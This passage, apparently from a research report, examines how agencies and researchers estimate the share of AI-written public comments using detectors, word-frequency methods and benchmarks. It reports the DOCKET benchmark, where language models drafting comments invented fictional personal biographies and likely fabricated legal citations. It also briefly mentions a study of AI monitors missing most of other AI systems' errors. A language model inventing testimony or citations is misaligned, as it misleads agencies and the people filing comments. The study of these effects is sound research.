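Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, 1,195 of 50,000 is 2.39 percent, and (2.39 − 0.5) / (95 − 0.5) gives back the true 2 percent. But the formula works only with the right error rates. Here is what an agency would conclude from the same 1,195 flags under other assumptions:

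| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed true positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated AI-written comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.5% | about 1,260 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 2.0% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 60% | 3.2% | about 1,590 |
| 2% | 95% | 0.4% | about 210 |
| 3% | 95% | below zero | none |

The estimated share of AI-written comments depends mostly on the detector's false positive rate when AI text is rare, and on its true positive rate when AI text is common. If the detector flagged 30 percent of the docket, raising the assumed false positive rate from 0.5 to 2 percent would lower the estimate only from about 31 to 30 percent, but lowering the assumed true positive rate from 95 to 60 percent would raise it to about 50 percent.

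In the last row of the table, the flagged share is smaller than the assumed false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often peer reviewers raise similar points, sets such results to zero. The researchers estimated the margin of error by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of papers and slightly different error rates. This margin accounts for chance errors in measuring the rates, but not for the possibility that they were measured on the wrong kind of text.

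A low share of flagged comments doesn't show that a docket contains little AI text if the detector may be missing most of it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about language models that check the work of other AI systems. If the checker flags nothing, no correction can reveal the true rate, and people have to inspect some cases themselves. The same applies to an agency whose detector finds no AI text in a docket full of 30-word comments.

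### Estimating the share from word frequencies

Distribution methods work without judging individual texts. They rely on language models using some words much more often than people do. After ChatGPT's release, for instance, "meticulous" became almost 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence of one AI conference's peer reviews.

Suppose the word "pivotal" appears in 2 of every 1,000 comments written by humans and 100 of every 1,000 written by a language model. If it appears in 12 of every 1,000 comments in a new docket, the best estimate of the AI-written share is (12 − 2) / (100 − 2), or about 10 percent. This is the same formula as before, with the word as a very weak detector. One word gives an unreliable estimate, so Liang and colleagues combined all the nontechnical adjectives in the reviews they studied.

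They treated the collection as a mixture of two sources:

(1 − *α*)*P* + *αQ*

*P* is the probability distribution of human texts, *Q* is that of AI texts, and *α* is the AI share they wanted to find. They estimated it in four steps:

1. They took reviews from before ChatGPT as the human examples, and had a language model review papers to produce the AI examples.
2. For each adjective, they counted the share of human and AI sentences that contained it. Multiplying these probabilities together gave *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*), the likelihood of a whole sentence *x* under each source. Adjectives missing from the sentence counted too.
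3. They mixed human and AI examples in known proportions, from 0 to 25 percent AI, to check that the method recovered the right answer.
4. For the real reviews, they chose the *α* that made the observed sentences most probable. This is the value that maximises Σ log[(1 − *α*)*P*(*xᵢ*) + *αQ*(*xᵢ*)], the sum over all the sentences.

In the tests, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth, including for conferences that had supplied no training examples. Having ChatGPT correct the grammar of human reviews hardly changed the estimates. But when ChatGPT expanded short outlines into full reviews, the method counted those as AI text. It would therefore treat a comment that a model wrote from the nurse's notes much like one that the model made up entirely.

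Because the method doesn't identify individual comments as AI-written, it suits an agency or a researcher who wants to follow a trend. It needs a large collection, though, and would be of little use on a docket of forty comments. Copies can also distort the estimate, because the formula treats every text as independent. If 10,000 people send a form letter that happens to contain "vital" and "robust", the estimate could jump even if nobody used AI. Removing duplicates first prevents this, but the result is then the AI share of distinct texts, not of all submissions.

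### When nobody knows the error rates

Both kinds of estimate depend on error rates or word frequencies from text resembling the docket, and developers' published figures may not apply to it. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of Pangram's open version so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the human texts in a standard test set. On web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online, it flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the bilingual ones.

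An agency that trusted the 1 percent false positive rate could badly overestimate AI use. If the actual rate was 4.5 percent and nobody had used AI, the corrected estimate would still be 3.7 percent, or about 1,900 comments out of 50,000. Pangram's commercial version did better than this, flagging only 2 of the 20,100 old pages Visokay and colleagues tested it on.

Distribution methods can fail in the same way. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied Liang and colleagues' method to computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. The method classed 13.1 percent of review papers as AI-generated but only 1.9 percent of other papers, probably because the two genres use different adjectives. Pangram flagged none. Even after Elazar and Antoniak corrected for these false positives, the distribution method's estimate for review papers was higher than Pangram's for 2023 (12.9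 percent compared with 7.4) and lower for 2025 (28.2 percent compared with 43.3).

Old dockets give agencies a good source of human text. An agency could run a detector on comments it received before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and treat every flag as a mistake, as Visokay and colleagues did with web pages. Ideally, the old comments would be similar in subject and length to the ones being checked. If the detector flagged 10 of 2,000 old comments, the false positive rate would be 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9 percent.

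The sample should include each form letter only once, because a detector that misjudged a popular one would make the same mistake thousands of times. Visokay and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in websites, where false positives were concentrated on particular sites, probably because of their page templates.

An agency can't measure a detector's true positive rate on old comments, because they contain almost no AI text. It would have to generate its own examples, and the result would depend on the models and instructions it used. In Visokay and colleagues' tests on English text, the true positive rate of Pangram's open version ranged from 66 to 100 percent, depending on the test set. Binoculars' rate ranged from 36 to 73 percent, but on actual web pages its estimated true and false positive rates were nearly equal. The correction formula divides by the difference between those two rates,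 so it can't produce a useful estimate when the difference is close to zero.

### Timing and addresses

Records of how comments arrived can reveal automation that is not evident from their wording. CMS's site blocked Weiss's laptop after 897 comments, although readers could not tell that a machine had written them. An agency can look for bursts of submissions, unusually regular gaps between them, or many names sharing one address.

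These signs can have innocent causes, such as a bulk upload by an advocacy group or a public library whose users share an address. A rush of AI-written text near the deadline isn't proof of a campaign either. Liang and colleagues found a slightly higher share of AI-written text in peer reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline, and suggest that reviewers short of time turned to ChatGPT.

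According to the White House, Regulations.gov uses a reCAPTCHA test to check that a person is submitting the comment, but someone who pastes in a chatbot's essay will pass.

Submission times and IP addresses are most useful when combined with the text. A thousand comments making the same argument are much more likely to come from a single sender if they all arrived at night from three addresses. Outside researchers can seldom check this, because agencies publish the comments but usually not the connection records.

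### What a flag does not reveal

Detectors may wrongly flag some groups of commenters more often than others. Liang and colleagues note that many trained detectors are biased against writers of non-dominant language varieties. People writing in a second language may also use common words and simple sentences, which a perplexity-based detector can misclassify as AI-written because they are predictable. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI measured error rates for second-language writers separately.

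Even a modest bias against second-language writers could have a large effect. Suppose an immigration rule draws 50,000 comments, all written without AI, and a tenth are from second-language writers. If the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of that group and 0.5 percent of everyone else, it flags 250 second-language writers and 225 others, so a tenth of the commenters receive more than half of the false flags. Many second-language writers also have a good reason to use a chatbot for translation or grammar, so the detector could correctly flag them more often too.

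Visokay and colleagues caution that a detector's flag supports a much narrower claim than people tend to draw from it. They cite the Caine Prize for African Writing, which put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's writer denies using AI, and a detector's score can't establish whether that is true.

Even a perfect detector would not settle the main questions for an agency, which are whether a comment is sincere and whether the person named on it agreed to it. It would flag a sincere letter that a nurse wrote with AI, but not a letter that a lobbyist wrote without AI and filed in a retired teacher's name. The agency would have to ask the teacher whether he had agreed to it.

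## How much of the record is AI-written

We found only two published tests that ran an AI detector on whole dockets. They covered 851 comments in three US proceedings, and their estimates of the AI-written share ranged from about 1 percent to 30 percent. We found no estimate for Regulations.gov as a whole or for any docket with a mass comment campaign.

Spangher and colleagues have already collected millions of public comments. Researchers could estimate the share written by AI by running a detector on 10,000 of them, drawn from many dockets, which would cost $500 or less at Pangram's prices.

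### Two FCC proceedings

The Technology Policy Institute ran Pangram on every comment in two FCC proceedings from 2025. One, about replacing traditional telephone networks with internet-based ones, had 61 comments, and the other, about satellite licensing, had 83. Pangram classed 131 of the 144 comments, or 91 percent, as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 showed some sign of AI, mostly faint. Only four comments scored above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

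Pangram scores each filing in separate windows of text. It flagged 45 of 972 windows (4.6 percent) in the telephone proceeding and 11 of 919 (1.2 percent) in the satellite proceeding. Long filings count for more in this measure because they contain more windows, and these filings were long, at about 13 windows each.

AI use can vary within a single comment, as a filing from the Brazilian satellite operator Embratel TVSAT shows. The first seven of its 17 windows, which cover the company's background and its arguments on foreign ownership, project milestones and surety bonds, all scored 4 percent or less. Seven of the other ten scored above 50 percent, including passages on satellite spacing and coordination agreements. If Pangram flagged every window above 50 percent, this filing accounted for seven of the 11 flagged windows in its proceeding.

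The institute thinks lawyers wrote the parts that needed their expertise and used AI for the routine ones. That is plausible, but the highest score, 79 percent, went to a five-point proposal for changing how operators report their satellites' positions, which doesn't seem especially routine. The scores also follow page order, so perhaps two people split the work and only one used a chatbot. Another possibility is that the detector gives higher scores to formulaic legal prose.

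Most of the commenters were companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, and neither proceeding attracted a mass campaign. The institute acknowledges that AI-written comments are more likely to appear in large numbers where a large number of comments can be mistaken for public support. Its result is good evidence about expert dockets in 2025 but only weak evidence about other dockets.

### A docket on student aid

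In 2025 the Department of Education took written comments for a public hearing on student loans and grants, before it had drafted any rules. Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes*, reports that Originality.ai's detector flagged 215 of 707 comments (30 percent) as likely AI-written. Lambert is director of marketing and sales at Originality.ai, which sells the detector, and gives no error rate.

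False positives are unlikely to explain the result. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, this detector wrongly flagged about 2 percent of short reviews, but it would have to wrongly flag about 30 percent of human-written comments for the docket to contain no AI text. Missed AI text affects the estimate more. Given the detector's miss rates at its middle threshold in the same tests, the true share would be between 30 and 47 percent.

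Those figures cover only comments of at least 100 words, which leaves out 417 of the docket's 1,124. If the flags are right, the AI-written share of the whole docket is between 19 percent, if nobody used AI for the short comments, and 56 percent, if everybody did. The lower figure is probably closer, since few people need AI to write so short a comment. Among the tested comments, the flagged share is higher when measured by words, at about 37 percent, because flagged comments averaged 250 words and the others 185.

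Lambert also concludes that AI text was concentrated in the most important subjects, because 84 percent of the flagged comments mentioned eligibility and only 13 percent mentioned loan forgiveness. Testing that conclusion requires the same percentages for human-written comments, which Lambert does not give. Comment length could also affect the percentages, because longer comments are more likely to contain any given keyword.

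The gap between the two tests may reflect a real difference in AI use, since telecoms companies have lawyers to write their filings and borrowers worried about repayments usually don't. But the tests also used different detectors, which could account for some of the gap.

### Complaints, lawsuits and web pages

Researchers have measured AI use more often in other kinds of public writing than in docket comments. Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that handles disputes with banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies, are probably the most similar to docket comments. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the word-frequency method to 687,241 of these complaints in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. The estimated AI share of the text was 1.5 percent before ChatGPT's release, which must be error.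 It reached 15.3 percent by August 2023 and 17.7 percent a year later.

The levelling-off could mean that everyone inclined to use a chatbot had already started, or that AI text had become harder to recognise. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the same estimates, notes that the method cannot reliably detect heavily edited AI text, so the figures are more likely too low than too high.

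Copying makes it harder to estimate how much of the record is AI-written. McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, compared 3.8 million published complaints with one another. After masking details such as dates and amounts, McKenna, a fraud consultant who had Claude write up the results, found that 59.3 percent of the 2025 complaints were word-for-word copies of another complaint. Many came from templates for getting bad debts deleted from a credit record. One letter, which McKenna attributes to AI, begins "In the quiet humdrum of everyday life" and was submitted 5,097 times.

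If Liang and colleagues did not remove duplicate letters first, a single chatbot-written letter could count thousands of times in their estimate. This might explain some of the odd differences between states, where the estimated AI-written share ranges from 2.6 percent in West Virginia to 29.2 percent in Arkansas. Arkansas had 7,376 complaints in the sample, so about 850 extra copies of an AI-written letter would raise its share from the national rate to 29.2 percent.

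People in McKenna's data also rarely gave away their AI use by accident. Only 103 of the 3.8 million complaints still contained a chatbot's opening line, such as "Sure, I can help you with that". In another group of 9,617 letters built on one template, 9,345 had unique wording, so a program had clearly reworded them, but it could have been a language model or something simpler. Outsiders will not be able to follow the trend much further because the bureau announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing the text of complaints, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026).

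The figure is similar for lawsuits filed by people without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (2026) scored complaints in US federal courts on features such as typical AI vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a standard form, the share with high scores rose 13.9 percentage points above its level before generative AI.

Estimates of AI writing are much lower for web pages. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI writing or editing on 10 percent of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. In early 2026, the rate was 4.6 percent for .org addresses, which many advocacy groups use, and 0.8 percent for .gov addresses.

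The share of .gov pages with signs of AI is almost no evidence of how many comments are AI-written. About five of the 669 pages sampled had such signs, and Pew Research Center estimates that its detector flagged about 1 percent of pages even before ChatGPT existed. Government staff write those pages, and many are years old, whereas every comment in a current docket is new. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the AI share was 35 percent, though only 10 to 15 percent of all pages had a date.

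| Texts | Date | Tool | What the share counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two FCC proceedings | 2025 | Pangram | Comments | 1% fully AI, 9% with any sign |
| Same | 2025 | Pangram | Windows of text | 4.6% and 1.2% |
| Student aid docket | 2025 | Originality.ai | Comments of 100 words or more | 30% |
| CFPB complaints | August 2024 | Word frequencies | Text | 17.7% |
| Corporate press releases (Newswire) | September 2024 | Word frequencies | Text | 23.8% |
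| United Nations press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | Word frequencies | Text | 13.7% |
| Federal lawsuits without a lawyer or standard form | Since generative AI | Style indicators | Complaints | 13.9%, net |
| .com web pages | Early 2026 | Open Pangram | Pages | 9.4% |
| .org web pages | Early 2026 | Open Pangram | Pages | 4.6% |
| .gov web pages | Early 2026 | Open Pangram | Pages | 0.8% |

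A reasonable guess is that 15 to 30 percent of comments are AI-written in dockets where members of the public submit their own comments, and that the share is well below that in expert dockets. The lower end could already be out of date because it relies on complaints from 2024, and Pew's rate for AI-written .com pages roughly doubled between mid-2024 and early 2026.

### What officials report

The IRS docket on digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, is the best-known federal case of suspected large-scale AI use. The agency proposed a rule on reporting transactions in these assets in August 2023, and 44,821 comments appeared on Regulations.gov. IRS officials told GAO that AI had increased the number of comments. Some commenters reported using AI, which GAO's auditors confirmed. Others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would drown out their own concerns.

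This evidence doesn't establish what percentage of comments were AI-written. "Some" could mean twenty people or twenty thousand, and IRS officials said in January 2026 that they could not identify comments written with AI. The docket also contained ordinary duplicates, which the agency's software helped it find. The officials said that the volume of comments had not substantially delayed the final rule, which Congress overturned in 2025.

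Four months after the digital-assets proposal, the IRS proposed a rule on a tax credit for clean hydrogen and received 29,989 comments. This time officials attributed the volume to interest groups that had given their members templates, so the two dockets' totals alone are not enough to identify which one had the AI problem.

The most dramatic figure comes from Anil Chaudhry, an adviser on AI at the Department of Transportation. FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* quotes him as saying that a request to industry used to bring in "maybe 10" responses and now brings in 500, "because everybody puts it in a chatbot". He gave these round numbers at a conference and offered no measurement to support them. Taken literally, they would mean AI was responsible for 98 percent of the responses. He was also talking about requests for information and proposals,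 which companies answer in the hope of winning government business, whereas most people who comment on a rule have much less to gain.

Similar reports come from other countries. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 surges in demand on public services across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources blamed on AI. The cases include comments on environmental assessments in Germany, consultations on local plans in Britain, and a consultation on Japan's energy plan, where the authorities blocked some submissions by IP address. Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of the cases.

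Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many independent sources to have made the same mistake. But the sources may not be independent, since an official who has read about AI flooding other agencies will be quicker to suspect it at their own. The study also began with 2,288 services and kept only cases where somebody had blamed AI, so it could not have found that AI was usually not the cause. Schmitz and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their data how much AI contributed, and that some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release.

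### Why more comments do not mean more AI

A docket's comment count can itself be wrong. Regulations.gov's comment form used to let anyone who attached a file say how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a White House proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000.

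That is still a huge response, but Marcum and Paine offer an explanation that doesn't involve AI. Earlier versions of the grant rules were dull and drew few comments, while the 2026 proposal would give political officials priority over peer review in awarding research money. A Census Bureau proposal that also passed 100,000 comments would exclude undocumented immigrants from the count used to allocate seats in Congress, and opponents organised against it.

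Copied templates can also produce a surge without AI. One of McKenna's templates, a garbled legal argument about "estoppel by silence", had circulated since the early 2000s and seldom appeared in more than a few hundred complaints a month. After a TikTok video in November 2024 and a paid online post in January 2025, it appeared in 28,263 complaints in one year.

By a rough estimate, AI text made up about a fifth of the increase in complaints to the CFPB from 2023 to 2024. Complaints rose from 1,657,600 to 3,187,900, according to American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff*. If Liang and colleagues' August estimates held for each whole year and for unpublished complaints too, AI text would be equivalent to about 250,000 complaints in 2023 and 560,000 in 2024. AI may have contributed in other ways, such as by helping firms file complaints automatically, but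 most of the added text would still have come from people or templates.

Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026) reports that complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau doubled again in 2025, to 6.6 million, and that 88 percent of them were about credit reporting. The bureau has since changed its complaint portal to reduce AI-generated and duplicate complaints, according to American Banker's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal citing abuse*.

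AI use can also be common in dockets with an ordinary number of comments. The student aid docket had only 1,124 comments, but commenters had used a chatbot to help write a third of the longer ones. If people who would have commented anyway start using a chatbot, the AI share rises without changing the total.

A rise in volume is better evidence of AI writing when there is something to compare it with. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) examines how many people go to court without a lawyer. In federal civil rights suits, where they have to draft a complaint, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26 percent in 2010–2022 to 38 percent in 2025. Filings in California's small-claims courts, which use a one-page form, did not rise. If people had become more willing to sue in general, both should have increased.

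Researchers could compare comment dockets in much the same way, by separating campaigns that ask people to write their own letters from those that ask only for a signature. A controversial rule should increase both kinds of comment, but a chatbot saves work only for people writing their own letters.

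## What positions language models take when asked to comment

When someone pastes a proposal into a chatbot and asks for a comment without saying which side to take, the model chooses the position. The largest study of what models write in that situation is DOCKET, by Spangher and colleagues, who also counted the near-copies on Regulations.gov. They compared the points that five language models raised about proposed rules with those that real commenters had raised about the same rules.

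### From comments to claims

The team collected 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies, covering 2016 to 2026. The results exclude about 30.6 million comments from the FCC because the team has not yet run its matching software on comments from outside Regulations.gov. Of the 11.7 million comments on Regulations.gov, about 8.3 million had text the software could use.

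A rule can contain dozens of requirements and a comment can make several points, so the team split both into smaller parts. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, divided the rules into provisions, each a single obligation, permission, prohibition, condition or exception. A proposed limit on commercial catches of gray triggerfish became three provisions: the limit of 25 fish, the condition that it applies until the fleet reaches its quota, and an exception for what happens afterwards.

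Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, split the comments into 13.6 million claims, which are specific statements about a provision. It extracted five claims from a letter by the American Civil Liberties Union about a Homeland Security database, including one that the rule could stop people from seeing or correcting their own records. The team used one comment from each group of near-copies, so a form letter with 50,000 signatures counts once.

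Software then matched claims to provisions in three stages:

1. An embedding model, which works much like Kao's word vectors, picked out the claims and provisions closest in meaning.
2. A second model read both texts of each pair together and discarded unlikely matches.
3. GPT-5 mini decided whether the claim really addressed the provision.

In the last stage, GPT-5 mini at first tended to reject pairs in which the two sides disagreed, and its verdicts agreed with 67 percent of 274 hand-checked matches from the net neutrality docket. After the team added an instruction that opposing a text counts as addressing it, agreement rose to 96 percent.

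The human checks on the other labels were more limited than the main text suggests. There, Spangher and colleagues report that annotators checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps and found 95 percent of them accurate. The appendix describes one person checking 104 labels, about ten per step, and accepting 97 of the 102 they could judge. The annotator also saw the model's answer first, which makes it easier to agree. Nobody had yet checked the labels that record whether a claim supports or opposes a proposal, or what kind of argument it makes, and some of the study's most striking results depend on those labels.

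### What the benchmark measures

The benchmark uses 558 dockets whose proposals had 5 to 100 provisions and drew at least three matched claims. Together they contain 43,371 distinct human claims. The five models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama.

Each model received a set of provisions and had to list the claims that members of the public were "likely to submit" about them. The task was therefore to predict other people's comments, though Spangher and colleagues describe it as asking how the rule should change. The prompt included no request for the model's own view and no user's view.

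They scored the forecasts in two ways:

precision = model claims that match a human claim / all model claims

recall = human claims that match a model claim / all human claims

A model can raise its recall by listing more claims. Suppose people make eight distinct claims about a hospital staffing rule and a model lists ten. Three of the model's claims match human ones, and they cover four human claims because one of the three is close to two of them. Precision, the share of the model's claims that match, is 3/10, or 30 percent. Recall, the share of human claims covered, is 4/8, or 50 percent. If the model lists 30 claims instead, and six of them match and cover seven human claims, precision falls to 20 percent but recall rises to 88 percent.

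The table gives the average scores across dockets. In the persona runs, the model wrote seven comments for each docket, each as a different kind of commenter, and the team pooled the results.

| Model | Precision | Precision with personas | Recall | Recall with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 21.0% | 27.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 19.8% | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 60.4% |
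| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 30.3% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 22.1% | not given | 35.1% | not given |

Precision ranges from 18 to 33 percent. The abstract gives a range of 18 to 30 percent, which matches the results for plain prompts but leaves out Llama 3.3 with personas.

Most of the unmatched claims that lowered these scores were still on the subject. Between 55 and 63 percent of the models' claims addressed a topic that commenters had raised but made a different point about it, and only 8 to 17 percent had no counterpart at all. The study gives no precision score for people, but many human claims probably have no match either, because half of the provisions that attracted any comment drew no more than two distinct comments. An agency may also need to hear a point that nobody else has made.

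Language models may have written some of the "human" claims, because the team did not try to identify AI-written comments. Any such claims would make the models' claims look more similar to people's than they are.

To test framing and style, the models wrote full comments, and Llama 3.3 listed the kinds of argument and the writing habits in each. Between 65 and 82 percent of these also appeared in human comments on the same docket. Spangher and colleagues conclude that models imitate the sound of public comments much better than their substance, which is probably right, though the scores exaggerate the difference. A broad style label such as "uses technical terminology" is far easier to match than a specific claim, such as a particular objection to a 30-day deadline. The software also compared each style or framing with every human category in the docket, but compared each claim with only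 the three most similar human claims.

### Many amendments and few objections

The clearest difference was in what the comments wanted. The team compared GPT-5 mini's claims, from the plain prompt, with the human ones.

| | GPT-5 mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| **What the claim wants** | | |
| Change the provision | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose it outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Support it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
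| **Main kind of argument** | | |
| Procedural | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Technical | 16.9% | 22.1% |
| Legal | 12.4% | 16.2% |
| Economic | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| Values, such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The typical procedural complaint was that a provision was unclear or that the agency had not explained how it would work. The prompt may have caused some of these complaints, because the models saw summaries of the provisions without the agency's explanation. The prompt also included an instruction to refer to "particular requirements, thresholds, or actors", which is easier to follow when requesting a longer deadline than when rejecting a provision outright.

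Human commenters also addressed only 46 percent of the provisions in a docket and concentrated on a few of those, while the models' claims covered 78 to 99 percent. GPT-5 mini wrote about 46 claims per docket regardless of how much the public had to say, so its lists gave little indication of which provisions people cared about.

Arguments from experience were rare in these lists, but the models readily invented experience when they wrote full comments. The paper prints extracts from four comments on a renewable-fuel docket, three of which include fictional biographies. The plain prompt gave GPT-5 no identity, but told it to write as a real member of the public would and to draw on operational experience where relevant. GPT-5 wrote a letter from a "Midwestern small-business owner" with a delivery fleet. GPT-5 mini, in the role of an ordinary citizen, described friends and cousins who had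 taken second jobs or left town after a biodiesel plant cut its shifts. An agency can't use this testimony, just as it couldn't have used that of Weiss's imaginary social worker. Anyone who filed such a letter under their own name without reading it closely would be making false claims about their own life.

In their plain form, the models cited a statute in 1.0 percent of their claims, compared with 15.9 percent for humans. Telling a model to cite legal authority raised the figure to 85.8 percent, but Spangher and colleagues think many of those citations were probably invented. When they supplied evidence from real comments instead, the models cited a statute in 26.4 percent of claims.

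### Which commenters the models agree with

To find out whose side the models took, the team had GPT-4o mini compare each model claim with similar human ones and label each pair "same", "related", "different" or "opposing". If a pilots' union wants longer rest periods and the model's claim does too, the pair is "same". If the model's claim is that rest periods should be shorter, the pair is "opposing". A claim about how airlines should record rest periods would be "related" and would not count. The agreement rate is

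agreement = same / (same + opposing)

so 60 "same" pairs and 40 "opposing" ones give 60 percent, however many pairs are merely related. The measure covers only the 21 to 33 percent of model claims that took a position on a point some commenter had also addressed.

| | Individuals | Industry | Advocacy groups | Government bodies | Expert groups | Labour unions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
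| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 59% | 56% | 68% | 49% | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59% | 60% | 55% | 65% | 51% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 68% | 62% | 66% | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 41% | 44% | 44% | 47% | 42% | 26% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 49% | 55% | 49% | 68% | 40% | 46% | 53% |
| Human commenters | 86% | 77% | 71% | – | – | – | 75% |

Spangher and colleagues conclude that most models' positions align with those of government and industry, and align least with those of labour. "Government" here means public bodies that filed comments, such as state agencies, not the agency proposing the rule.

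The models raised industry's points no more often than labour's. After the team adjusted for who had commented in each docket, every group's share of the claims that models also raised was within 4 percent of its expected share. The difference appeared only in the position a model took when it raised the same point as a commenter.

Much of the labour gap comes from the subject matter. In the benchmark, 46 percent of labour claims are from Federal Aviation Administration dockets and three-quarters are about safety, so the results reflect unions' safety demands, largely in aviation, more than unions' demands in general. The models agreed less with safety claims, whoever made them. Pooled over the five models, the agreement rate was 44 percent for labour and 54 percent for the other groups. Labour's rate would have been 49 percent if it had raised the same mix of concerns as everyone else. The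 models also argued both sides of labour's points about twice as often as other groups' points, which pulls the rate towards 50 percent.

People may not agree with labour much either. In the same dockets, randomly chosen commenters agreed with labour in 67 percent of pairs, compared with 75 percent overall, but the labour figure comes from only six pairs and has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 96 percent. The team also tested human claims from other dockets at the same agency, which agreed with labour 14 percent of the time and with the other groups 23 to 36 percent of the time. This second comparison is rough because the claims were about different rules.

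Spangher and colleagues write in the main text that models disagree with labour even more than other commenters do, but in the appendix they conclude that, on these baselines, models are no more opposed to labour than other commenters. The appendix's conclusion is more persuasive, because the main text's claim would need a much larger sample of labour pairs.

The judging model adds more uncertainty. Four other models confirmed only 18 to 33 percent of GPT-4o mini's "opposing" labels and mostly changed the rest to "related". In the example with 60 "same" and 40 "opposing" pairs, keeping only a quarter of the "opposing" labels would raise agreement from 60 to 86 percent. The table's percentages are therefore unreliable as absolute levels. The gap between labour and the other groups is more reliable, since it also appeared with two further judges, and a person who checked 52 pairs without seeing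 the labels agreed with GPT-4o mini on 45 of them.

Newer models may behave differently. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, dates from 2025 and ran at a low reasoning setting. It had the smallest gap between agreement with labour and agreement with industry, with labour 7 points lower, compared with 21 points lower for GPT-4o mini. The confidence interval for GPT-5's agreement with labour is 53 to 71 percent, which includes its figure for industry.

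Other research suggests that language models are unlikely to favour business in general. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) had a language model rate economic policies, including regulatory changes, in 640 scenarios and found that it leaned left. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) tested 20 models on questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of markets expect opposite effects. Seventeen were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention, and the models' mistakes also tended to favour intervention.

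A model's position also depends on the task. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that 66 models were centre-left on a Swiss political questionnaire but closer to the centre on actual referendum proposals. Comments on a rule also address concrete proposals, so a model that favours workplace safety in principle could still object to a specific inspection requirement.

### What a persona changes

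Researchers often try to get a wider range of views from a model by giving it a persona. Spangher and colleagues used seven: industry, labour, advocacy, expert, government, law firm and individual. Each was a short description, such as one of a union that focuses on workers' safety and cites their experience on the job.

Personas raised recall by 12 to 27 points, mostly because the models wrote three to six times as many claims. Llama 3.3 wrote about half as many, but its recall still rose by 12 points. Precision changed by at most 2.2 points.

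Assigning personas also changed the GPT models' agreement with labour by no more than five percentage points, pooled across all seven personas. Agreement rose from 26 to 44 percent in the larger Llama model and fell from 46 to 36 percent in the smaller one. These figures can't show whether a model given the labour persona sides with labour, because they combine claims made under that persona with those made under the industry persona and five others.

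Agreement rates varied by 20 to 40 percentage points depending on the persona a model was given. GPT-5 agreed with labour 76 percent of the time when it wrote as a government body and 51 percent when it wrote as an individual. But personas hardly helped models produce the claims that the corresponding groups had actually made. Claims written under a persona matched that group's claims 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance would predict, and other groups' claims 1.03 to 1.07 times as often.

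A one-paragraph persona specifies whom a model should speak for but gives it no new information. Supplying facts from comments on other rules raised GPT-5's precision from 18.1 to 24.7 percent, a larger gain than any persona produced, but its recall fell from 37.8 to 28.6 percent.

Personas show similar limits when researchers use them to simulate a public debate. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated citizens often revised their positions during a discussion. But in five of the six models, the group's average mix of positions ended up nearly the same whether or not its members saw one another's arguments.

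### When the user has an opinion

Most people who comment on a rule already have a view of it, and they can tell the model what that view is. Tests of political writing suggest that models usually argue for the view they are given.

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built 2.49 million prompts by combining 212 political issues with 3,916 templates from real requests, such as "write a blog about". They tested eight models available in November 2024. When the prompt took no side, each model gave one kind of response most of the time on at least 70 percent of the issues, counting neutrality as one kind. On a subset of 20 issues, the models' positions were closer to those of Democratic voters in the United States than to those of Republican voters. Explicit instructions could steer them to either side of most issues.

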